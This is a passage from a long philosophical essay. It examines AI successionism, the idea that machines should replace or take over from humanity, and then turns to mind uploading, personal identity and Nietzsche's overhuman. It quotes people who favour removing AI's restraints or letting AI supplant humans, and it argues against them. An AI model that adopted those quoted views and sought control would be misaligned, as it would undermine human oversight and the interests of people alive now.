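Faggella's argument is better than Verdon's because he specifies what he thinks would make the machines valuable and makes the handover depend on their having it. He would see no reason to step aside for an intelligent machine that felt nothing. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, and people would need one before the handover, since they could not take control back if they turned out to be wrong. A machine that sought control would also have a strong reason to appear worthy of it.

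The demand for new powers gives his case less support. If powers made a being valuable in themselves, a brilliant torturer would be worth more than a happy child. Intelligence has the same problem, since few people believe that a physicist's life is worth more than a gardener's. Complexity, another popular criterion, is even less convincing once defined. The standard mathematical measure, named after Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints a thing. By that measure a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Tolstoy, because Tolstoy's prose has patterns that allow a shorter program and the random letters have none.

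### A civilisation that feels nothing

Suppose that in the year 5000 machines live around a thousand stars, and the last human died two thousand years earlier. The machines have proved theorems that no human could have stated. They write symphonies, hold elections and compose elegies for machines that wear out. Nobody starves and there are no wars. An economist, a historian or a music critic who studied this civilisation from outside would have to rank it above ours on every measure they knew. But none of the machines feels anything. Damage does not hurt them, and the symphonies give them no pleasure.

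In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called a society like this a Disneyland without children. Most people feel that something has gone terribly wrong in it, and it can't be a lack of intelligence, knowledge, complexity or growth, because the machines have more of all of those than we do. Anyone who shares the feeling should therefore doubt that those are what make a world good. Such a society would fulfil the drive towards intelligence that Verdon attributes to the universe, but Faggella could object to it because the flame has gone out.

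A successionist might reply that the story is impossible. Many philosophers think that having a mind consists of processing information in the right way, so a machine that did everything a human mind does would feel what a human feels. That may well be true of a machine that copies the brain's workings in detail. But the machines in the story only have to produce the same kinds of results, and they could do so in a quite different way, just as a pocket calculator gets the right answer without working it out the way a child does.

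The other possible reply is that the unfeeling civilisation is still good. Some serious philosophers have held similar views. In 1903 G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Yet in the same book he wrote that by far the most valuable things we know of are the enjoyment of beautiful objects and the pleasures of human company, which a civilisation without experience would lack.

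Most successionists would probably say instead that the machines might feel something and that the possible gain is worth the risk. As a rough illustration, suppose a future with only humans is worth 1, and a future with only machines is worth 1,000 if they are conscious and happy and 0 if they feel nothing. Suppose also that humans in a shared future keep 0.01% of the resources, and that this is enough for them to live as well as they would have alone.

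| Future | Machines conscious | Machines not conscious | Average, with a 1% chance that they are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines only | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 1,000.9 | 1 | about 11 |

Someone who judges by expected value would prefer the machines to the humans even if the machines had only a 1% chance of being conscious. This is partly a reason to distrust expected value, since anyone can make an unlikely outcome look attractive by promising a larger benefit. But the same person should like the shared future best. At a 1% chance, replacing humans would be better than sharing only if humans used more than 10% of the resources. If the machines were certain to be conscious, that threshold would fall to 0.1%.

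These numbers don't account for the possibility that the machines are conscious and miserable, which would be far worse than if they felt nothing. They also depend on the assumption that sharing works. A successionist could fairly say that humans who insisted on a veto over everything the machines did would hold them back, but that is a reason for humans to give up the veto rather than die out.

### The charge of speciesism

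One charge against the opponents of succession, "speciesism", became famous through a quarrel between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, which Vox dates to 2015. Musk told the story again in December 2026 on a podcast from the American magazine *Tablet*. In a Chinese digest of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls telling Page at a birthday party in the Napa Valley that they had to make sure the future still had humans in it, and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk says this was the last straw and that he started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

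This story flatters Musk, but he is not its only source. The physicist Max Tegmark heard the two men arguing at a party and gave a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. He sounds optimistic about machines, and it is not clear that he would have accepted human extinction for the sake of digital life.

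The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argued that ignoring an animal's pain because of its species is like ignoring a person's pain because of their race, and that equal interests deserve equal consideration. If machines come to feel things, the principle covers them too. It would be dreadful for a company to keep millions of suffering minds as property, and successionists are right to worry about that. However, human interests still count under Singer's principle, so killing people for the convenience of machines would be as wrong as killing conscious machines for ours. By his own account, Musk asked only that humans continue to exist.

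To conclude from this that machines should replace humans, Page would also need to assume that people have a duty to create as much value as possible, whoever has it. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, rejects this assumption, arguing that value is always value *to someone*, that there is no cosmic vantage point from which to assign it, and that "we're valuable to us".

If Samuel means that nothing can be valuable unless somebody values it, the lives of conscious machines could be valuable just as ours are, since the machines would value them. Her point works better against the duty to create such machines. Never building a happy machine deprives nobody, whereas people alive now would lose everything if machines replaced them. The philosopher Jan Narveson made a similar point in 1973, writing that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

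But someone who is neutral about creating happy people can't easily explain why it would be sad if everyone stopped having children, since no one would be missing out. Most opponents of succession think it would be sad, so they probably need some other reason for wanting humanity to continue.

One possible reason to side with humanity is loyalty. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death, the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who come to Earth and conclude that it would be better to get rid of us. He thought the proper response to a human who agreed with them was to ask "Which side are you on?", which is more or less what Musk asked Page. For Williams, people are entitled to start from their attachment to human beings, without first showing that humans matter to the universe.

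Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, which makes the comparison uncomfortable. A partial answer is that loyalty permits some things and not others. A father may save his own daughter from a burning house before he saves a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's daughter to get a better house for his own. Similarly, loyalty to humans can entitle us to refuse to hand over the world to machines, but not to build machines that suffer and then ignore their suffering.

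### A room in New York

In September 2025 Samuel went to Faggella's invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. One of them, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool. Faggella told him he was brave to come, because he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

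Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told her that people should ask AI to work out how to merge humans with machines and then remove its restraints. He said only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving, because the AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would, in a sense, live on.

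Samuel says this is not a fringe view. Her evidence is that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and several influential think tanks were there, and that prominent investors have taken up e/acc. Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put the label in his social media profile.

This shows that successionists have access to important people, but not how many of those people share their view. Carson was at the symposium too, and he disagreed with it. Plenty of people put "e/acc" in their profiles because they dislike regulation. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price has also found the attitude inside the industry and calls its holders the "cheerful apocalyptics". Still, a handful of people can be enough if they work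 in the right place, as the researcher on the balcony did.

He could not accept it on behalf of eight billion other people. He can decide that his own death doesn't matter much on a cosmic scale, but everyone else has a claim to be asked, and most of them would very likely say no.

A successionist may answer that nobody consents to big changes in history, since no one voted on agriculture and no child agrees to be born. Both examples are true, but neither involved a small group of people deliberately arranging for everybody else to die out. The consent objection would not apply, however, if people freely decided over several centuries to have no children, grew fond of the machines they lived with and left the world to them, because nobody would have wronged anybody. Anyone who thinks that something precious would still have been lost must believe that human existence is good for some reason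 other than that humans want it.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who also worked on the gradual disempowerment argument, tries to explain why the idea spreads. He argues that watching AI progress while knowing the risks is painful, and that ideologies will emerge to relieve the pain by describing the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This fits the researcher on the balcony rather well, since a man who builds AI and fears what it may do can feel much better if he decides that extinction would be fine.

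Kulveit's theory explains only why people might believe in succession, and a belief people hold because it comforts them can still be true. The same pressure would also produce the belief that AI is all hype, which is just as comforting to someone who would prefer not to worry. The theory would also be hard to distinguish from a more ordinary one, that people who already admire machines more than humans tend to take jobs building machines.

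### Musk's bootloader

According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk wrote on Twitter on August 3, 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that unfortunately this role looked increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on and then has nothing left to do.

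On October 5, 2026, Musk sounded much happier about the phrase when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took him to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples us on its way to colonising the universe. The magazine asked Musk's AI company, xAI, whether successionism was its policy, but got no immediate answer. In Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more calmly that Musk had recast his old warning while still stressing the risks of AI.

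Taken literally, Musk's post leaves open whether machines ought to take humanity's place. It gives a success condition for humanity without specifying whether humans would still be around to enjoy that success. The bootloader metaphor is more troubling, because a bootloader exists only to start something else, and this time Musk did not say he hoped the metaphor was wrong.

In December, the *Tablet* podcast pressed Elon Musk on whether machines should replace humans. He predicted that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but did not think humans should therefore give way to it. His main reason was that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have shown that they can survive on Earth, so they should remain as a safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* likewise reports that he wants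 both kinds of intelligence to expand.

That is a clear rejection of replacement, though the reason he gave is shaky. People keep a spare tyre because the others might fail, so if machines proved perfectly reliable for a thousand years, the case for keeping humans as spares would be gone. He also said, more warmly, that the future he likes best is that of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after humans and want them to flourish. But those machines run nearly everything, so in Musk's favourite future humans survive and live very pleasantly, with machines in control.

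### Humanist answers

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a letter setting out Catholic teaching), discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives underlying the promises of AI. In a passage that LaPresse (2026) quotes, he writes of "an urgent duty to remain profoundly human". He says that God has given people their humanity and revealed it fully in Christ, and that no machine will ever replace it.

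This view disputes step 1 of the successionist argument. If people are precious because of what they can do or feel, something that does or feels more could be more precious. But if their worth is a gift from God, it doesn't depend on their abilities, and a machine that outdoes them in every way has not earned the right to replace them. Most successionists, however, don't believe in God, so they have an obvious reason to reject this argument.

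Immanuel Kant offered a version that depends less on faith. In 1785 he wrote that everything has either a price, which means something else can replace it as an equivalent, or a dignity, which means it has no equivalent. A better brother would not make up for the loss of a brother in the way that another five-pound note would make up for the loss of the first. Kant gave dignity to all rational beings, not just humans, so a machine might have it too. But its dignity would exist alongside ours, and nobody could justify our extinction on the grounds that there would be much more dignity afterwards.

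Samuel thinks Pope Leo's humanism is not enough. On her reading, he wants people to use technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species, and he locates value in fixed human traits. She replies that "human" has never been a fixed category, since even our jaws changed shape when our ancestors took up farming. Her complaint is reasonable against a humanism that ignores change, but it is slightly unfair to Leo, who thinks people can become "more than human" through grace, not engineering. His account does not, however, help someone decide whether to get a brain implant.

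The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who teaches at Edinburgh, calls the idea of a fixed human nature "the naive version of humanism", according to Vox. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who held that human beings have to make themselves by continually deciding, individually and together, what to become. Vallor fears that AI will hinder this because it learns from records of what people have already done and presents that past to them as though it were their future.

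Vallor can accept enormous changes in human beings and still reject their replacement by machines. If what matters is that people continue to make themselves, then handing that task to machines would be a loss, however well the machines did it. She can also reject Verdon's call to follow the universe, since people who follow a trend avoid deciding for themselves.

Vallor's view is less helpful for deciding which changes to refuse. If people make themselves, they could become almost anything, including machines, or even decide to be the last generation. She answers that choosing well takes practical wisdom, courage and other virtues that people have to cultivate, and that it can't be reduced to a formula. That is probably true, but it won't settle an argument with someone who thinks it would be wise to let machines take humanity's place.

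The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the whole debate focuses on the wrong people. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the term "AI successionism", which Samuel and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström have both used in writing about the movement. Torres argues that the term directs attention to people who would hand the world to AI, and away from a larger group who reject AI successors but still want posthumans to take over from our species. People in this larger group hope to become posthuman themselves, and want an obedient superintelligence that will help them merge with machines or upload their minds.

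Torres is right that the species could disappear either way, and that many people who would be horrified by Faggella's symposium are comfortable with its disappearance. But Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", which lumps someone who wants to live for ten thousand years in a new body with someone who doesn't mind if everybody dies. These positions are very different if the person in the new body is the same person who went in, but if that person is only a copy with the same memories, the difference is much smaller than the people making the plans suppose.

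## Whether a person merged with a machine would survive

Many transhumanists accept that machines will outthink the human brain, and they plan to merge with the machines. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the brain to outside computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the machine part of a person's intelligence would far outgrow the biological part. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging is probably the best outcome people can hope for. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and machines should form "one team".

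He defined merging loosely. People could plug electrodes into their brains, he wrote, or all become close friends with a chatbot, and he thought the merge had already begun because "our phones control us". Neither the chatbot nor the phone would achieve his aim of preventing a contest between people and machines, because friends are still two parties who can fall out, and someone whose phone controls them has already lost that contest.

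Altman also has a more drastic version in mind. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he said in 2016 that he would love people to upload their brains to the cloud, and he has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for that purpose. *The Nation* also quotes him as saying in May 2026 that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. In January 2026, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own start-up for connecting brains to computers, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026).

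### What implants can do

Brain implants in 2026 mostly restore what illness or injury took away. Electrodes deep in the brain ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants let deaf people hear. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis described a man with motor neurone disease who could barely make himself understood. They put 256 electrodes into the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer turned the signals into words. It got about 97% of them right, at roughly thirty words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. In the same year Noland Arbaugh, who had lost the use of his limbs in a swimming accident, used an implant from Musk's company Neuralink to play computer chess by thinking about moving the cursor.

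Brain-computer interfaces carry messages between a brain and a computer. They don't make the brain think better, and a healthy person who consulted an AI through one would be in much the same position as someone who types quickly on a phone.

Better implants would raise a different problem, because the brain would do a shrinking share of the merged person's thinking. Suppose the brain and the machine each do half of the thinking at first, and the machine doubles in power every year while the brain stays the same. After ten years the brain contributes about a thousandth of the total, and after twenty about a millionth. If the brain still has to approve every decision, it slows the machine down, and the merged person will lose to machines that don't have to wait for a brain. If it doesn't, the human part no longer controls what the merged person does.

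### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Moravec saw this problem early. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) points out that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, and says that even a genetically engineered superhuman would be only "a second-rate kind of robot". He argued that putting a human brain into a robot body would not help either, because the brain is the main handicap, so he imagined an operation to move the mind out of it.

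The patient lies awake beside a computer that has no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons, and the surgeon writes a program that behaves as that layer does. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the real tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells it replaces and moves down to the next layer, continuing until the skull is empty. The old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one, in a style and colour they chose.

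In an earlier version, the surgeon replaced clumps of about a hundred neurons. The brain has roughly a billion such clumps, so a surgeon who replaced one every second would need more than thirty years to finish.

The button is a weak test of whether the patient's experience has changed. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will report throughout the operation that nothing has changed, even if their experience has changed or they are slowly losing consciousness.

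David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that consciousness would probably last throughout an operation that gradually replaced a person's neurons with artificial parts. If it were lost, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one particular neuron, or some even smaller part, would switch off a whole mind, which is hard to believe. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see only in black and white, for example, while sincerely describing the nurse's scarf as red. That patient would be rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers also finds implausible.

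Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. However, their brains are damaged and they walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would function perfectly. His argument is good if a program can reproduce everything that neurons do, which he assumes for the sake of argument. In that case, someone would probably wake up in the new body, but that person might not be the patient.

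### A pattern and its copies

Moravec thought a person merged with a machine would survive. His *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) contrasts two views of what a person is. On the view he calls body identity, a person is a particular piece of living matter, and destroying that matter kills the person. On pattern identity, which he prefers, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he writes. "The rest is mere jelly." *You Won’t Survive a Merger With AI*, in Nautilus, calls the second view patternism and connects it with the idea that the mind is software.

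Imagining a brain being replaced gradually makes patternism attractive. In Chalmers's version, surgeons replace 1% of the brain of a man called Dave every month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. If replacing 1% never turns him into someone else, he is still Dave after a hundred months, when none of his original brain is left.

Step-by-step arguments like this can fail, since a man who loses all his hair goes bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. Dave might survive each step a little less than completely, so that the operation gradually kills him. Chalmers doubts this, because the matter in our brains changes over the years anyway and we don't think this is killing us. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but much less sure about a single scan that destroys the brain, and says he would hesitate before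 having one.

Chalmers hesitates because of a case in which the scan leaves the brain intact. The result is two conscious beings, whom he calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has the old body, and most people would say that he keeps his house and his wife. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into the original.

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made a similar case more vivid in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that a scanner on Earth records his body and a machine on Mars builds a perfect replica from new matter. The scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He can talk to the man on Mars, who will live for another forty years. When Parfit pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. In a version from Parfit (1987), the replica tells him not to worry and promises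 to look after his children and write the book he has planned.

Moravec replies that a person is like a sentence. If a printer makes ten thousand copies of "I am not jelly", there is still one message, and it survives until the last copy is gone. Two copies of a person are likewise one person at the moment of copying. They become two as their lives diverge, so killing either one a year later would be murder. If the original dies five minutes after the scan, only those five minutes of life are lost. Moravec regards any greater reluctance to die with a recent backup as an attitude left over from when people could not be copied.

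Some sedatives stop patients from remembering the start of an operation, and nobody thinks those patients have died. But the same brain wakes up afterward, so someone who believes in bodily continuity can explain this equally well. A person, unlike a sentence, can also anticipate future experiences. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be content that the novel exists in other copies, because a novel doesn't experience anything. But the man with the bad heart will feel his heart attack, and it will hurt just as much whether or not there is a man on Mars.

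Bodily continuity explains the pinch well but gives implausible answers elsewhere. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines that he is partly paralysed and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons graft Parfit's head onto his twin's healthy body. If a person is a body, the man who wakes up is the twin, who wrongly believes he is Parfit. Hardly anyone would accept that. A defender can reply that the brain is the part of the body that counts, but must then say whether the person survives when Moravec's surgeon starts replacing it.

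### If identity is not what matters

Parfit concluded that people worry about the wrong question when they ask whether a future person would "really" be them. He thought a person's continued existence consists only in physical and mental continuities, such as memory, character and intention, and that there is no soul or other separate self whose survival is all or nothing. Suppose surgeons replace 30%, 50% or 70% of his cells at once. On this view, someone who knows exactly which cells they replace, and what the patient will be like on waking, knows everything that happens. Asking whether the patient is "really" Parfit is like asking whether a stereo with half its components replaced is the same stereo.

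Parfit thought that mental continuity is most of what matters in survival, and that a person can have it without identity. If a scan destroyed someone's brain and two computers each received a complete copy of the mind, the copies would be two people. They couldn't both be identical with the original, and neither would have a better claim to be. A strict theory of identity therefore says the original has ceased to exist, although it would have counted a single copy as survival. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He thought that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival, whatever one calls the result.

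| View | Slow replacement | One copy, brain destroyed | Two copies, brain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's pattern identity | Survives | Survives | Survives in both, until they diverge |
| Bodily continuity | Probably dies | Dies | Dies |
| Unbranched mental continuity | Survives | Survives | Ceases to exist |
| Parfit on what matters | About as good as survival | About as good as survival | About as good as survival |

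Transhumanists often cite Parfit as an ally, but Ralph Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, thinks Parfit's view ruins their case. Weir says they rely on two incompatible views of the self. They want to become posthuman because they care intensely about their own survival, which makes sense if the self is something deep and all or nothing. But they think uploading will work because the self is only a pattern, in which case, according to Parfit, survival matters much less than people suppose.

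They could borrow a reply from Ernest Sosa, another philosopher. If a man loves cubes and learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces, he should value such solids. Likewise, people who discover that survival is only continuity should value continuity. Weir answers with the example of a man who prizes amethyst because he thinks it prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he has a good reason to prize it less.

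Which comparison fits depends on what people want from survival. Someone who wants to finish a book and see her grandchildren grow up can get that from continuity. Transhumanists can also argue that if survival is only continuity, no one has ever had more than that, and uploading would offer as much as going to sleep and waking up tomorrow. Few readers of Parfit have stopped looking after their future selves.

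Weir's other point is harder to answer. Continuity comes in degrees, so a person who values it should avoid enhancements that change them a great deal, and transhumanists want enormous changes. Moravec expected uploaded people to think a thousand times faster, edit their own programs to put off boredom, and swap memories and skills until they remembered mostly other people's lives. Suppose an upload loses 1% of its remaining original memories and character in each year it experiences. After 500 such years, less than 1% is left. At a thousand times human speed, those years take six months, so a person might survive being uploaded and still be gone half a year later.

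### Hayles on information and bodies

All these arguments assume that engineers could extract a pattern from the brain. N. Katherine Hayles rejects this assumption. She began *How We Became Posthuman* after reading Moravec's description of the operation, which struck her as a nightmare, and she wanted to find out how an intelligent man could believe in it. Bendle (2002), in *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology*, quotes her summary of the belief that "information can circulate unchanged among different material substrates". Hayles holds that information exists only in some material form, and that this form affects what the information is and does.

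She traces the belief to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its founders met in New York between 1946 and 1953 at a series of conferences chaired by Warren McCulloch. The mathematician Claude Shannon had recently defined the information in a message by how improbable the message is. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one with a one-in-eight chance carries three bits. The number of bits doesn't depend on what the message is about or whether it travels by ink or by radio. Shannon left out meaning on purpose, because a telephone engineer has to transmit every message equally well.

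The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed defining information by what a message does to the person who receives it. His definition kept information tied to a body and a situation, but using it would have meant measuring the state of someone's mind, and Shannon's definition was far easier to work with. Hayles thinks scientists then forgot why they had chosen Shannon's definition and began to treat information as something that moves from place to place unchanged. By 1950 Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, was discussing whether it might be possible in principle to telegraph a human being.

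Hayles divides the later history into three stages. Until about 1960, researchers concentrated on homeostasis, the way a system such as a thermostat keeps itself steady. From then until about 1985, they focused on reflexivity, which treats the observer as part of the system. The third stage is virtuality, in which people see material things as mere carriers of patterns. Moravec's surgeon, who throws away the brain and keeps the program, belongs to this stage.

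The history explains why the idea seems obvious to many engineers, but an idea that began as a convenience can still be true. To counter Moravec, Hayles must claim that a human mind needs something like a human body. The weaker claim that information always needs a body isn't enough, because Moravec gives his patients a computer and a robot. He once wondered whether a mind needs hardware at all, but admitted that he wasn't prepared to take the thought further.

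Chalmers argues that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation and being wet is not. He thinks consciousness is also a matter of organisation. For Hayles, human thought is more like wetness, because it depends on hormones, muscles and a gut as well as neurons. An engineer could try to simulate those too, but the job would be much bigger than Moravec supposed.

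Her objection also raises a problem that simulating more of the body would not solve. Computers are designed so that people can move software from one machine to another, but brains are not, and a brain's memories lie partly in the connections that do the thinking. Anyone copying a person would have to decide which details belong to the pattern and which can be discarded. If they left out something that mattered, the copy might be a slightly different person who was sure that nothing had been lost.

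### Roden and the posthumans who leave

The British philosopher David Roden takes the possibility of strange successors more seriously than Hayles does, and is less confident than Moravec that anyone can describe them. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he sets out his disconnection thesis. People, languages, laws, tools and farm animals form a huge system in which each part has a role. Something becomes posthuman when technological change lets it leave that system and pursue its own ends, or when it descends from something that did. Dingoes are a rough parallel, since their ancestors came to Australia with people and dingoes now live without them.

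Bostrom defines posthumans by their capacities, whereas Roden defines them by their independence, and the two definitions can give different answers. An uploaded accountant who thinks a thousand times faster but still files tax returns for clients has not become posthuman in Roden's sense. A network of machines that ran its own power stations and served nobody would qualify, even if it was not especially clever.

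Roden argues that posthumans might not think or value things in ways we could understand. Their nature would depend on technologies that don't exist yet, and people could find out what they were like only by making or becoming them. So it may be impossible to judge beforehand whether a posthuman world would be good.

Even becoming an upload might not settle whether a person survives the process. The American philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and say it is marvellous. They may be right, but the change also gave them a vampire's tastes. An upload's enthusiasm would be similar evidence, since uploading might also have changed what the person values.

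Roden's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that people can say nothing useful in advance. We can tell that an alien mind would be bad for us if it wanted our farmland, even if we don't understand that mind. His argument is more persuasive about how good posthuman life would be for posthumans, which is what transhumanists usually promote. And if people can't judge a step until they have taken it, they have a reason to prefer reversible steps, and leaving the human system probably isn't reversible.

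### Coexistence and replacement

Beings that had left the human system would not need the people still in it, and Torres thinks those people would not survive long. Torres distinguishes between transforming humans into posthumans, as Altman's merge would, and replacing them with machines built from scratch. Successionists accept replacement, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island.

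Torres also distinguishes the coexistence view, in which posthumans appear and ordinary humans carry on beside them, from the replacement view, in which posthumans take over and ordinary humans disappear. Torres grants that someone can hold the coexistence view sincerely, but calls it "totally implausible" because humans would be useless in a world run by posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to what they considered better purposes.

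Humans might survive even if both reasons are correct, because people don't always destroy what is useless and in the way. Farmers in central Africa could use the forest where mountain gorillas live, but rangers have protected it, and the number of gorillas has risen from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than a thousand. Posthumans with a galaxy to use might also lose very little by leaving one planet to humans.

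The comparison with gorillas is not entirely reassuring, however, because they live in a few small parks after people took most of the land around them, usually without wanting to harm gorillas. Even if leaving the Earth alone requires little sacrifice, everyone with the power to take it must be willing to make that sacrifice, century after century. Goodwill towards the planet also need not extend to its inhabitants. The Nation quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that digital posthumans might clear the humans off the Earth and "leave the entire place as a park".

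Torres is therefore right that coexistence would be precarious, but goes too far in saying that our species would "obviously" die out. Torres treats posthumans as strangers who would decide whether humans are worth keeping. If people became posthuman by merging with machines, however, the posthumans would be former humans, at least at first, with parents and friends who had stayed behind. A woman who uploaded her mind and still loved her brother would have a strong reason to keep the planet habitable for him.

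How long she keeps that reason depends on how much of her character and memory she keeps. If she edits her character and trades her memories as freely as Moravec expected, she may soon care no more about her brother than a machine built from scratch would. Moravec accepted this, writing that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on by themselves or together with transcriptions of us, because after enough time nobody could tell the results apart.

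## What Nietzsche meant by overcoming the human

A century before Moravec, the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) wrote that the human is something people must overcome, and many writers on posthumans have quoted him. He called what surpasses the human the *Übermensch*, which English translators have rendered as "superman", "overman" and "overhuman".

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), Nietzsche gave the idea of overcoming the human to a fictional teacher, Zarathustra, who talks in the style of the Bible. Attributing the idea to Nietzsche himself requires some care because scholars no longer assume that he agreed with everything Zarathustra says, as Knoll points out in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*.

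### The speech in the marketplace

After ten years alone on a mountain, Zarathustra comes down to a town where a crowd is waiting for a tightrope walker, and announces that he will teach them the overhuman. On the way he has met a hermit who still praises God, and has wondered how the old man has not heard that God is dead. Nietzsche meant that belief in the Christian God was no longer credible, so people were also losing the purpose Christianity had given their lives.

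Zarathustra offers people a new purpose, the overhuman, which he calls "the meaning of the earth." He begs his listeners not to believe anyone who promises them a better world in heaven. He then tells them to let their will say that the overhuman *shall be* the meaning of the earth. People therefore have to choose this purpose, and cannot find it by studying nature. Sutton and Verdon, by contrast, start from the direction they think the universe is already moving in.

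For Nietzsche, anyone who wants to change must first feel contempt for what they are. Zarathustra tells the crowd that the greatest experience they can have is the hour when their own happiness, reason and virtue seem poor and complacent to them. He complains that their reason does not crave knowledge as a lion craves food, but he never asks them to think faster.

Humanity, he continues, is a rope between animal and overhuman, stretched over an abyss, and people are great because they are a bridge and not a purpose. He loves those who "go under" in order to cross over. The German verb, *untergehen*, is the ordinary word for the sun setting and also means to perish. One of the people he loves is the inventor who builds a house for the overhuman.

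The crowd laughs and thinks he is introducing the tightrope walker. So Zarathustra tries to shame them by describing the last man, a comfortable person who no longer strives for anything. Last men keep warm, look after their health and live longer than anyone else. They work because it entertains them, but not hard enough to tire themselves. Nobody is rich or poor, nobody wants to rule or obey, and anyone who feels differently goes to the asylum voluntarily. "We invented happiness," they say, and blink. The crowd shouts that they would like to be last men and that Zarathustra can keep his overhuman.

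Many readers will sympathise with the crowd. Zarathustra objects that last men can no longer despise themselves and so can't want to become anything better. He doesn't claim that they are secretly miserable, so his objection won't persuade someone who thinks contentment is all that matters. But people who felt uneasy about a future in which machines do everything useful and humans play games have felt some of its force.

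In the prologue of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a tightrope walker is halfway across when a jester runs out behind him, calls him a sloth and leaps over him. The man panics, falls and dies. Zamosc (2021), in *Joyful Transhumanism*, takes the scene as a warning that people who rush the crossing, or make a mockery of it, will ruin it. The prologue alone doesn't settle whether this reading is right, since Zarathustra ends it by promising to leap over those who hesitate. But in part III he says that there are many ways of overcoming the human and that only a jester thinks one can also jump over it.

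### Why life has to overcome itself

Zarathustra explains why anything should want to surpass itself in the part II chapter "On Self-Overcoming" (*Self-Surpassing* in the older translation published by Standard Ebooks). He says that all the living things he has watched obey, and that those that cannot obey themselves take orders from something else. He thinks commanding is harder than obeying because whoever commands takes a risk, even when commanding himself. A man who orders himself to stop drinking, for example, has to both enforce the order and suffer from it.

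Zarathustra calls the drive behind all this the will to power. Life, personified as a woman, tells him her secret: "I am that which must ever surpass itself." She says she must soon oppose whatever she creates and loves.

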